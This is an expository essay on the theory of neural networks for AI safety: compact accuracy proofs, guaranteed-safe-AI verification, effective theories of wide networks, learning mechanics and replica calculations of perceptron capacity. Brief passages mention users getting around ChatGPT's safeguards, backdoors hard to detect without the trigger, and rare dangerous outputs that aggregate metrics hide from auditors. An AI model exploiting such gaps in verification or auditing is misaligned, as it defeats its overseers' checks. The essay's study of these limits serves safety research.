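Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation on a network's weights gives a lower bound on its accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular network. The record is much longer than the theorem, so the number of arithmetic operations in it serves as the length of the proof.

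The researchers compared 102 ways of doing the calculation. The longest, brute force, runs the network on every input. A "cubic" proof considers only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network gives the right answer with each smaller number as the third, it also gives the right answer when several of those smaller numbers appear together. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the input is.

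The other 100 strategies are "subcubic". They avoid looping over three numbers at once by treating parts of the network separately and assuming the worst case for each. Some also replace the matrix of attention scores with a simpler approximation and bound the error.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
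| Subcubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Subcubic, with a cruder error bound on one component | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |
| No calculation | none | 0% |

The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points weaker. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 weakens the bound by a further 25 points.

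The "mean+diff" trick addresses the problem that x₂ caused in the interval example. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can loop over only two variables at a time. Minimizing f and g separately may use a different y for each. The trick moves the average of g over z into the first part, where it must use the same y as f, and leaves only the variation around that average for the second. When g depends mostly on y, the resulting bound is close to the true minimum. The researchers knew where to apply the trick because they had already found which parts of the network barely vary.

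Understanding a network helps more as its input gets longer. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof guarantees 88.4 percent accuracy on average and takes under two minutes.

Gross and colleagues also found an obstacle, which they call compounding structureless noise. The matrix of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices, and one simple pattern accounts for almost all of it. Approximating the whole product by that pattern leaves a small error, but approximating each factor separately and assuming the errors combine in the worst possible way gives an error bound orders of magnitude too large, which makes the bound on accuracy useless. The independent random signs in the first section's example likewise add up to far less than their worst case.

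### Guaranteed safe AI

"Output the largest number" is an exact specification, and the network's only effect is its output. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees for systems that act in the world, which need three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
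- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The certificate may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the limits of testing. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months. Tests also depend on assumptions that can stop holding. For example, a car that drives a million miles safely may do worse once other drivers learn to behave aggressively around it. They also compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

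Dalrymple set up a program called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to develop these ideas. By 2026, the clearest technical progress was in verification. Besides the VNN-COMP results, this included *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 12,504 formal specifications to test whether language models can write programs that provably meet them. These specifications are for ordinary software and are much easier to write than a definition of harm. A guarantee for a general-purpose AI assistant is still a long way off, since verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, let alone its effects on the world.

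The main objection is that the proof depends on a world model and a specification that nobody has proved. A proof about ACAS Xu covers the advice the network gives for certain sensor readings, but not whether those readings are accurate. The problem is worse with language. One VNN-COMP benchmark is meant to test whether a classifier gives the right answer for every paraphrase of a sentence. Its designers generated some paraphrases, converted them to lists of numbers, and took the smallest box that contains them. The verifier can prove that the classifier is right everywhere in the box, but a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside it.

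Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to define and that specifications often differ from what people intended. They reply that a guarantee can cover several world models and specifications, or a probability distribution over them, and that a world model should include too many possible effects rather than too few. They add that testing also needs strong assumptions, for instance that inputs after release will resemble the test inputs. With an explicit world model, other people can at least examine the assumptions.

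This reply is convincing for a system with a narrow task and well-understood physics, such as collision avoidance, but much weaker for a system that talks to people and writes software. A cautious world model would have to allow for so many consequences that hardly any useful action could be proved safe, and a less cautious model could leave out a harmful one.

### Incidental interactions

Even with a perfect specification, a network may be too complicated for a useful proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that large networks in general are too complicated, although ARC had supported the compact-proofs research. A proof must put a worst-case bound on every interaction between parts of the network, even those incidental to the behavior in question. As the max-of-four proofs get shorter, these bounds make up a growing share of the result.

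ARC gives the example of two units in an image classifier, an early and a late curve detector. The weights between them suggest that the late one responds to curves because the early one does. A proof would have to show that no other unit cancels the signal. It is hard to prove that a structure is absent, even when there is no reason to suspect one. Mathematicians have the same difficulty with the digits of π, which look random, though nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros. ARC would use a heuristic argument instead. For the max-of-four network, which a later section explains, ARC's heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

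Defenders of proof can answer that some of the looseness comes from the methods rather than from proof itself. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified 47.9 percent of the attention computations it tested in the second layer of GPT-2, while CROWN certified 0.2 percent. But those results covered only tiny input changes, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers. Using AI to write the proofs doesn't help if even the shortest proof of a useful bound is too long to check.

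Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. When Ladner and Althoff retrained one of their substitute networks this way, its certified error fell by about 90 percent. But training for verification can reduce accuracy. One classifier in Ladner and colleagues' competition report, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, correctly classified only 57 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and verifiers could certify its answer on 35 percent.

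Another option is to leave the large network unverified and have a small verified program block its unsafe actions. This could meet the aim of Dalrymple and colleagues, who want a guarantee for the whole system, including its other software and hardware. Someone would still have to specify which actions are unsafe.

Proof has a clearer advantage when an adversary may have tampered with the network. We can reasonably presume that no unit cancels the curve detector in a network that came from ordinary training, but an attacker could have added one on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a backdoor can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A sound verifier would never certify that a network with a backdoor is free of one, but with present methods it would usually also fail to certify a large network that has no backdoor.

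## The case for effective theories of wide networks

Verifying a network gets harder as it grows, because a proof has to bound what every unit might do. In physics, large systems are often easier to analyze. A liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody can calculate the path of each one, but temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how the air will push a piston. An effective theory describes a system in this way, using a few large-scale quantities, and is valid in a stated range. The ideal gas law, for example, becomes inaccurate when a gas is so dense that its molecules noticeably attract one another.

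Roberts and Yaida compare deep learning to the age of steam. Scientists first worked out the laws of thermodynamics from observation, and Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs later explained them through the statistics of molecules. Theorists of deep learning already know how each unit computes, so they can begin with a statistical explanation.

### Why width helps

Let θ be the starting parameters of a network and θ* the trained ones. Schematically, the trained network is

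f(x; θ*) = f + (θ* − θ) f′ + ½ (θ* − θ)² f″ + …

where f, f′ and f″ are the function and its derivatives with respect to the parameters at the start of training. The series has infinitely many terms. Each term is random because the starting weights are random, and θ* depends in a complicated way on the data and the training algorithm.

These difficulties all disappear if the width n goes to infinity while the depth L stays fixed. The terms from f″ onward vanish, which leaves a linearized network whose training has an exact solution, and f and f′ become independent. But this limit is too simple, because the network learns no new features and the solution doesn't depend on the training algorithm, although in practice it does. Roberts and Yaida therefore keep the first correction, of size 1/n, which brings back f″ and f‴, and drop everything that shrinks as 1/n² or faster. The calculation gets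 longer but stays finite.

### Critical initialization

Each unit computes z_i = b_i + Σ_j W_ij φ(z′_j), where z′_j belongs to the layer below. Suppose that each weight has variance C_W/n and each bias has variance C_b. If we hold the layer below fixed, z_i is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is exactly Gaussian, with variance

S = C_b + (C_W/n) Σ_j φ(z′_j)²

Every unit in the layer has the same S. It depends on random values in the layer below, but it contains an average over n units, so it settles to a fixed value K as n grows. Each unit is then Gaussian with variance K and independent of its neighbors. The variance in layer ℓ determines the variance in the next layer:

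K_(ℓ+1) = C_b + C_W ⟨φ(z)²⟩

The angle brackets stand for the average over a Gaussian z with variance K_ℓ.

For ReLU, φ(z)² equals z² when z is positive and zero otherwise, so its average is K_ℓ/2. Without biases, the recursion becomes

K_(ℓ+1) = (C_W/2) K_ℓ

With a weight variance of 1/n, C_W is 1 and K halves at every layer. After 20 layers, K is about a millionth of its starting value and the typical signal is about a thousandth of its original size. With a weight variance of 3/n, K would grow about 3,300-fold. Only 2/n keeps K constant. Physicists call this balance criticality. Gradients grow or shrink in the same way as they pass back through the layers, so a network far from criticality is hard to train.

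The network also has to keep different inputs distinguishable, and for some choices of φ a steady signal does not ensure this. Roberts and Yaida impose two conditions: neither a small difference in size between two inputs nor a small difference in direction may grow or shrink exponentially with depth. The table shows the results for ReLU, three smooth functions that resemble it (GELU, SWISH and softplus) and two S-shaped curves (tanh and the sigmoid).

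| Function φ | Critical weight variance | Critical bias variance | Behavior in deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2/n | 0 | K stays constant |
| tanh | 1/n | 0 | K falls slowly, as 1/(2ℓ) |
| GELU | 1.98/n | 0.17 | K is stable from one side only |
| SWISH | 1.99/n | 0.56 | K is stable from one side only |
| Sigmoid | none | none | the bias variance would have to be negative |
| Softplus | none | none | no value of K meets both conditions |

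Practitioners had used the value for ReLU since 2015 under the name Kaiming initialization, so it was not a new prediction. But the analysis gives a reason why softplus has a worse reputation than ReLU even though the two curves look alike. The advice on GELU and SWISH fits practice less well. Roberts and Yaida rank both below ReLU and recommend tanh to anyone who wants a smooth function, but GPT-2 uses GELU and many later language models use variants of SWISH. These models also have normalization layers, which rescale the signals as they pass through the network, so exact criticality at initialization probably matters less for them than for the plain networks in the calculation.

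### The first correction in 1/n

At finite width, S still fluctuates from one random network to another. Since every unit in a layer has the same S, the units are no longer independent. If S is large, they all tend to be far from zero, though their signs are still independent.

The size of this effect for ReLU takes only a few lines to calculate. The quantity φ(z)² has mean K/2, and the mean of its square is 3K²/2, so its variance is

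3K²/2 − K²/4 = 5K²/4

Dividing the variance by the squared mean, K²/4, gives a relative variance of 5. Averaging over n units reduces this to 5/n. Fluctuations carry over from each layer to the next, and each layer adds its own, so after L layers the relative variance of S is about 5L/n. For tanh it is about 2L/(3n). In a ReLU network with 10 layers of 1,000 units, S typically differs from its expected value by a little over 20 percent.

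The ratio L/n therefore matters more than the width alone, and a network of any fixed width moves further from the infinite-width description as it gets deeper. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) calls infinite width an unstable fixed point for this reason. Roberts and Yaida distinguish three regimes. When L/n is close to zero, the infinite-width theory is a decent description. When L/n is small but not negligible, they expect the first correction to be accurate, which a later section checks numerically. When L/n is large, networks from the same recipe differ so much that no simple description covers them. Among wide ReLU networks with as many layers as units per layer, the median of S is about a twelfth of its mean, because a few networks with very large signals pull the mean up.

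The neural tangent kernel is constant at infinite width, but at order 1/n it varies randomly between networks and changes during training. Each training step alters the gradients f′ by an amount that depends on f″, which changes the kernel and makes feature learning possible. Both effects grow with the depth-to-width ratio L/n, so a deeper network of the same width can learn features better but is less predictable.

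For tanh, the weight variance at the critical initialization also needs a correction, from 1/n to (1 + 2/(3n))/n, a change of less than 0.1 percent at n = 1,000. Without this correction, K is too small by a fraction of about L/(3n). The remaining terms of the series require successively smaller corrections. These matter more as L approaches n, but they soon become too small for the computer's number format to represent.

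### The best ratio of depth to width

If depth brings both a benefit and a cost, some ratio r = L/n should be best. Roberts and Yaida estimate it from mutual information, which measures how much someone learns about one set of units by observing another. They split the output layer of an untrained network into two halves of m units each and find

I = (m²/8)(νr)² − (m²(20 + 6m)/48)(νr)³ + …

where ν is 5 for ReLU and 2/3 for tanh. The first term grows with depth and the second eventually outweighs it. With n_out = 2m output units, the maximum is at

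r* = 4 / [(20 + 3n_out) ν]

For a classifier with 10 outputs, r* is 0.016 for ReLU and 0.12 for tanh. At a width of 1,000, these ratios give a depth of 16 layers for ReLU and 120 for tanh.

Roberts and Yaida extend the calculation to residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a copy of its input multiplied by a factor γ. Engineers introduced these connections because very deep plain networks had higher error than shallower ones, even on their training data. For ReLU, the critical weight variance becomes 2(1 − γ²)/n, and ν falls from 5 to (1 − γ²)(5 − γ²). With γ² = 0.9, ν is 0.41 and the best ratio of depth to width is about 12 times higher. This agrees with engineers' experience that residual connections make deeper networks trainable. In practice, γ is usually 1, and the only critical weight variance is then zero. According to Roberts and Yaida, this explains why such networks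 need additional methods to control their signals.

The evidence for r* is thin. The book reports no training runs that compare the predicted ratio with the depth that performs best. The formula also assumes that more mutual information between output units before training leads to a better network after training, which the 1/n expansion can't justify. Roberts and Yaida support this assumption by intuition and by analogy with methods that learn from unlabeled data. With 50,000 outputs, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, the formula gives a plain ReLU network an optimal depth of about one layer for every 190,000 units of width. It is hard to believe that the best depth for language models depends on vocabulary size in this way, even though they are not plain ReLU networks. The growth of fluctuations with L/n is much better supported, since it follows from a direct calculation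 that anyone can check on a computer.

### Feature learning without the correction

Roberts and Yaida study networks of finite width to account for feature learning. But networks in the mean-field limit learn features even at infinite width, because the smaller factor in front of their last layer makes the weights move further during training.

Chizat and colleagues showed the effect of such a factor in 2019 by training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate a network with three. They multiplied the larger network's output by a constant α. With α = 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With α = 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy".

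In the rich regime, networks don't need finite width to learn features, which weakens one argument for the 1/n expansion. Finite width may simply add noise. Simon and colleagues call this kind of belief the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare a practical network to a weather model that divides the atmosphere into a grid, where a finer grid takes more computation but comes closer to the continuous system. If the hypothesis is right, finite size generally makes a network worse and is worth accepting only because it saves data, memory and computation. A general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained any other way would refute it. No one has yet stated the hypothesis precisely, and theorists haven't agreed on the correct limit for depth. Signals change smoothly from layer to layer if each residual layer's contribution shrinks with depth L as 1/L, whereas they spread out randomly if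 it shrinks as 1/√L. Transformers learn different solutions in the two cases.

The expansion is still useful for calculating how far a particular finite network is from its limit. Several theorists have applied the same method around a rich limit.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and 13 co-authors argued that work like this is growing into a science, which they call learning mechanics. It would use coarse statistics, such as the loss or the sharpness of the loss surface, to describe how training proceeds, and would make predictions that experiments could refute. They presented five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics.

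| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable models | networks without the nonlinear function φ | the hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | infinite width | a gas with infinitely many molecules |
| Simple empirical laws | scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
| Understanding of hyperparameters (training settings) | µP | the Reynolds number of a fluid |
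| Universal behavior | different networks with similar internal representations | phase transitions in different materials |

Deep linear networks are a good example of the first line. They multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, so their output is linear in the input, but their training is not linear in the weights. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved it exactly for suitably simple inputs and starting weights. If a pattern in the data has strength s, and a is the strength that a two-layer network has learned so far, then

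da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Starting from a small value, *a* grows exponentially at a rate of about 2*s* and then levels off at *s*. The network therefore learns a pattern twice as strong in about half the time, and it learns the patterns one after another, strongest first. Ordinary nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, though no equally general calculation exists for them.

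For hyperparameters, Simon and colleagues cite the rule that doubling both the learning rate and the batch size in stochastic gradient descent, while halving the number of steps, leaves training nearly unchanged. Theorists derived this rule by approximating training as a continuous process with random noise. The same approach predicts that for adaptive optimizers such as Adam, the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

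The evidence for universal behavior is striking but less settled. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Language and vision models also develop more similar representations as they improve, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this second result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Both results, like scaling laws, are mainly observations for a theory to explain. Nobody can yet reliably predict a scaling law's exponent from the data and the architecture.

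Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means that any interim assumption about the weights must eventually follow from the equations of training. "Comprehensive" means that one picture should cover training, internal representations and final weights, without describing every detail. To be useful, the theory should greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning, help people design datasets and provide rigorous foundations for AI safety. "Humble" means being clear about where the theory breaks down, and Simon and colleagues expect theirs to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks.

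Proponents of effective theories prefer average-case predictions to worst-case bounds because a theory limited to guarantees would leave out most of what needs explaining. Such predictions also suit deep learning because researchers can record every weight in a network. However, agreement with experiment supports a formula only for networks like those tested.

### Critics and replies

Some AI safety researchers doubt that the program has achieved enough to justify its proponents' confidence. They point out that it has mostly explained things people already knew about, such as Kaiming initialization. The main exception is rules for scaling hyperparameters, such as µP, but the critics say that even these could have come from experiments or simple toy models. Engineers who train large language models reportedly make little use of the program's other results.

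Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one component can be useful before there is a theory of the whole model. Besides hyperparameter rules, they cite new optimizers and tangent-kernel methods for estimating which training examples influenced a given output. They add that major sciences took decades to develop, and that theorists have only recently had large, successful networks to study. These are good reasons to continue the research, but they don't show that the theory will extend to language models.

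Other skeptics think the data mainly explains why deep learning works, since very different architectures succeed on the same tasks. Simon and colleagues largely agree, and want a theory of data alongside a theory of how networks learn from it. The lack of a theory of data is a serious gap. For example, the calculation for deep linear networks takes the strengths of the patterns in the data as given and doesn't explain why photographs or sentences contain those patterns.

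Another objection is that AI will understand itself before human theorists understand it. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to work with AI during a transitional period, and argue that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can follow. The second point is stronger because it holds even if AI does most of the research.

The most important objection for safety is that coarse averages omit what an auditor needs to know. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, correcting the fault changes its average error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points. An auditor could use a theory to predict the loss perfectly and never detect the problem. Roberts and Yaida similarly calculate how much networks built and trained the same way vary, because a practitioner uses a single network and not the average of many, but an auditor can't tell from the size of that variation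 what the one network has learned. Critics conclude that learning mechanics is less ambitious than mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the features and algorithms inside a particular trained network.

Simon and colleagues accept this division of labor. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behavior to psychology, and expect safety work to need all three. They think theory can help interpretability by explaining how internal mechanisms form during training and by testing assumptions that interpretability researchers usually take for granted. Two such assumptions are that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of unit activities and that each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs. If the first assumption fails for a dangerous feature, an auditor who searches only for directions could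 miss that feature, so it would help to know when the assumption holds.

Interpretability has already helped theory. Interpretability researchers found that small networks trained on modular arithmetic represent numbers as waves of different frequencies, and theorists then worked out why training produces this solution. Theoretical support for auditing large models is less advanced. Simon and colleagues still list the formal definition of a "feature" as an open problem, and without one a theorist can't state exactly what an auditor should be able to find.

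## The case for statistical mechanics and the replica method

The effective theories of the previous section average over a network's random starting weights and take the training data as given. Statistical physicists usually treat the data as random too. The idea comes from the study of spin glasses, magnetic alloys in which the forces between atoms vary irregularly from pair to pair. Nobody can list the forces in a particular sample, so physicists draw them from a probability distribution and calculate how almost every large sample behaves. They call these random forces disorder, and in learning problems the training examples play the same role.

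Ringel (2025), in *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, gives a reason to settle for this kind of answer. If someone found equations that were quick to solve and gave the outputs of a network trained on one particular dataset, people could solve them instead of training the network, and so get its outputs with surprisingly little computation.

### The capacity of a perceptron

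The standard example is the perceptron, a single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of n inputs. It has to store m patterns, each a random input with a prescribed output of +1 or −1. If we multiply each input by its prescribed output and call the result g_a, the weights w must satisfy

g_a · w ≥ 0 for a = 1, …, m

Each condition rules out half of all weight vectors. The capacity is the largest ratio α = m/n at which some weight vector still satisfies every condition.

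No perceptron can store two patterns with the same input and opposite outputs, so a worst-case analysis is uninformative here. For random patterns, Thomas Cover found the exact probability of storage in 1965 by counting the regions into which m planes divide the space of weights. The chance that n continuous weights can store m patterns equals the chance that m − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than n heads. With 1,000 weights, the chance is about 99 percent for 1,900 patterns, exactly 50 percent for 2,000 and about 1.5 percent for 2,100. As n grows, the transition becomes a sharp threshold at 2 patterns per weight.

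### The replica trick

Cover's count does not extend to most other learning problems. Physicists have a more general method that starts from the partition function Z. Here Z is the volume of weight vectors that satisfy all the conditions, or their number if the weights are discrete.

The average of Z can be misleading. Suppose each weight must be +1 or −1. There are 2ⁿ weight vectors, and each satisfies all m conditions with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. With 1,000 weights and 900 patterns, the average is about 10³⁰, yet almost every dataset of this size has no solution at all. A few rare datasets with enormous numbers of solutions produce the average. The logarithm of Z is much less sensitive to rare cases, so physicists average ln Z instead. (To avoid the logarithm of zero, they first let weight vectors that violate a condition count a little.)

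It is hard to average a logarithm directly but often possible to average a power. The replica trick uses the identity

(1/n) E[ln Z] = lim_(s→0) (1/(ns)) ln E[Zˢ]

where E is the average over datasets. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average whole-number powers. For s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, Zˢ counts the ways to choose s weight vectors, called replicas, that all satisfy the same conditions. Averaging over the data leaves an expression that depends only on the overlaps q_ab = w_a · w_b/n between replicas. This step is usually sound.
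2. Let n go to infinity, so that one set of overlaps dominates. The identity requires s to go to zero first, and nothing justifies reversing the order in general.
3. Assume that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q. This is called replica symmetry. It is a natural guess because the replicas are interchangeable, but it is sometimes false.
4. Take the formula found for whole numbers and let s go to zero. Whole-number values do not determine the answer. For example, adding sin(πs) to ln E[Zˢ] changes nothing at s = 1, 2, 3, … but changes the slope at zero, which is the quantity the method is supposed to find.

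The trick works in simple cases. If ln Z is Gaussian with mean nμ and variance nσ², then E[Zˢ] = exp(nμs + nσ²s²/2). The right-hand side of the identity is then the limit of μ + σ²s/2 as s → 0, which is the correct value, μ. Taking the logarithm of E[Z] and dividing by n would instead give μ + σ²/2.

### Continuous and binary weights

Elizabeth Gardner applied the method to the perceptron in the late 1980s. As α increases, the set of solutions shrinks and any two solutions become more alike, so q rises. For continuous weights, the capacity is the point where q reaches 1. Gardner's formula is

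α = 1 / E[max(κ + g, 0)²]

where g is a standard Gaussian variable and κ is a safety margin, the amount by which each weighted sum must exceed zero when its standard deviation is 1. With no margin, the average is ½ and the capacity is 2, in agreement with Cover. The formula also covers cases that Cover's count does not. With κ = 1, for instance, the capacity falls to about 0.52.

For binary weights, the same symmetric assumption multiplies the capacity by 2/π, which gives 4/π, or about 1.27, at zero margin. *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (Nakajima, 2025) proves that the replica-symmetric equations have exactly one solution below this value and none at or above it. The equations are therefore well behaved, but the capacity they predict is too high. With n weights and m patterns, the average number of weight vectors that classify every pattern correctly is 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. The chance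 that any such vector exists is therefore at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ, so the capacity cannot exceed 1. With 1,000 weights and 1,100 patterns, the chance is below one in 10³⁰.

The logarithm of a volume can be arbitrarily negative, but the number of binary solutions is a whole number, so its logarithm cannot be negative while a solution exists. The replica-symmetric value of ln Z reaches zero at α ≈ 0.833 and is negative beyond it, a sign that the calculation is unreliable there. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted that this point is the true capacity. They replaced replica symmetry with a less restrictive assumption, in which two replicas either lie in the same tiny cluster of solutions or are far apart.

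Gong and Li (2026) prove a sharper version of this picture in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. For every ratio of patterns to weights that allows solutions, nearly all solutions are isolated, meaning that reaching another solution requires flipping at least a fixed fraction of the weights. In a typical solution, about √n of the conditions only just hold. Flipping a single weight breaks each of these with a fixed probability, so the chance that none breaks is about e^(−c√n) for some constant c.

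### Proofs of replica predictions

Spin-glass theorists had already encountered negative entropy at low temperature in the replica-symmetric solution of their standard model, which David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick published in 1975. Giorgio Parisi removed it with an elaborate way of breaking the symmetry between replicas. In 2003 Francesco Guerra proved that Parisi's formula bounds the true answer from one side, and in 2006 Michel Talagrand proved that the two are equal. Guerra's proof, which does not use replicas, connects the model to an easier one by a continuous path and shows that the error has the same sign everywhere along the path.

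Gardner's formula for continuous weights also became a theorem in 2003, when Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved it for all nonnegative margins. Their proof relies on convexity, which binary weights lack.

In 2019 Jean Barbier and colleagues proved replica formulas for generalized linear models, in which the output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs and possibly on noise. The inputs are random, a hidden "teacher" produces the outputs, and the learner is given the distributions of the teacher's weights and the noise. In this setting, the teacher's weights are statistically indistinguishable from a sample of the learner's posterior distribution. That makes replica symmetry much easier to justify than for a binary perceptron storing random outputs.

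For the binary perceptron at zero margin, mathematicians could at first prove only that the capacity is strictly between 0 and 1. The usual method compares the average of Z with the average of Z², and rare datasets dominate both. Huang explains in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) that the average of all the solutions is a vector that varies from dataset to dataset, and unusual positions of this vector inflate the averages. Jian Ding and Nike Sun dealt with this in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) by fixing an approximation to that vector before averaging. They took the approximation from equations physicists had developed for spin glasses. This gave a lower bound of 0.833, and Huang later proved the matching upper bound.

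Both theorems were conditional. Ding and Sun's required a certain function of one variable to be negative except at two points, and Huang's required a function of two variables never to be positive. Ordinary numerical calculations supported both conditions but did not prove them. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) verified them with interval arithmetic, the technique behind interval bound propagation. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work. Cross-checks caught two mistakes, including a wrong sign. Interval arithmetic could not have detected either mistake, because it guarantees the arithmetic but does not check whether the formulas are correct.

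The theorem now has no unverified numerical condition. Suppose the entries of the patterns are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the margin is zero. Then, as n grows, the capacity converges in probability to a constant between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. The theorem does not cover patterns with correlated entries, such as photographs. At other margins, Huang's upper bound still depends on numerical conditions.

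| Weights | Argument | Patterns per weight | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Cover's count, 1965 | 2 | theorem |
| Continuous | Gardner's replica calculation | 2 | proved |
| Binary | average number of solutions | at most 1 | theorem |
| Binary | replica symmetry up to q = 1 | 1.27 | false |
| Binary | Krauth and Mézard, 1989 | 0.833 | proved |

The proof came 37 years after the prediction, and it used the physicists' ideas as well as the value they predicted. This is good evidence that the replica method can be right long before anyone can justify it. But the same method also gave an incorrect value, 1.27, under a different assumption, and a separate counting argument was needed to show which assumption to trust.

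### Dynamical mean-field theory

The replica method describes the set of good weights and not how training reaches them. For training, physicists use dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which they also developed for spin glasses. It replaces the coupled equations for millions of weights with a random process for one representative weight or neuron. Two functions summarize the effect of all the others. In *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025), for example, the correlation function for the weights is

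C(t, t′) = E[(w(t) − w*)(w(t′) − w*)]

where w* is the target value of the weight. It measures how errors at two times are related. The response function measures how much a small push at time t′ changes the weight at a later time t. The representative weight has a memory, because a change in it affects the other weights, which later affect it in turn. Theorists look for functions C and R that reproduce themselves: when they simulate the process with these functions, its averages must give the same functions back.

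Mathematicians have proved such equations exact for some spin glasses and some learning problems. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) rigorously analyzes training in large residual networks using the cavity method, which calculates how a large system responds when one component is added or removed. Calculations are harder for deep nonlinear networks because the representative process is generally not Gaussian, but *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) notes that theorists can still solve the equations by random sampling.

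When the width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the number of overlaps between learned and target features grows too. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives equations for this case by steps that are openly non-rigorous, and conjectures that no finite set of summary statistics can replace them. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) tracks the distribution of the overlaps instead. Early in training, this distribution is close to Gaussian and a few variables are enough to describe it, but they are no longer enough once units start to learn individual features.

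### Networks with hidden layers

For decades, replica calculations covered single units, very narrow networks or networks whose hidden layers learn little. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extended them to networks with one or more hidden layers whose width is proportional to the number of inputs d. The number of training examples grows as d², roughly in line with the number of parameters. This setting is far from that of the 1/n expansion, which starts from a network whose width is much greater than the number of training examples. A teacher network with random weights labels the examples, and a student with the same architecture learns from them as well as is possible in principle.

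In a network with one hidden layer, the theory predicts two phases. With little data, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher without finding any of the teacher's hidden units. Beyond a critical amount of data, the student's hidden units begin to line up with individual units of the teacher, starting with those that have the largest output weights. With two hidden layers, the student learns the layer nearest the input first.

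Barbier and colleagues compared these predictions with networks of 150 to 200 inputs, whose weights they sampled using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The measured errors followed the predicted curves closely. But to reach the second phase they started the sampler at or near the teacher's weights, so the match confirms that the predicted solution exists but doesn't show that training would find it. From a random start, both the sampler and the Adam optimizer stalled at errors that the theory associates with the first phase. When all the teacher's output weights were equal, the time needed to escape grew exponentially with d. For ReLU networks, Adam stalled at twice the first-phase error. Making the student five times wider than the teacher lowered this to about 1.2 times the first-phase error, which matches the prediction for an average of five independently sampled students.

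They also tested the theory on MNIST digits reduced to 12 by 12 pixels, and it still worked well except when data were scarce. However, a random teacher network supplied the labels, so only the inputs were realistic.

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, used the cavity method to study a teacher whose features differ in importance. Let the i-th feature have output weight v_i proportional to i^(−β), with β > ½, and let m be the number of examples. A feature becomes learnable when (m/d)v_i², divided by the noise and the remaining error, exceeds a threshold. The number of learnable features therefore grows as

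k_c ∝ (m/d)^(1/(2β))

and the best possible error is proportional to k_c d/m. If β = 1, four times as much data doubles the number of learnable features and halves the error. Once the student has learned every feature, four times as much data cuts the error to a quarter. In experiments with a teacher of 100 hidden units, students trained with Adam followed these power laws if their width was close to k_c. Much wider students did worse because they fitted features that the data could not pin down. This derives a scaling law from assumptions about the task, but the importance of the features is one of those assumptions, and nobody has measured β for language.

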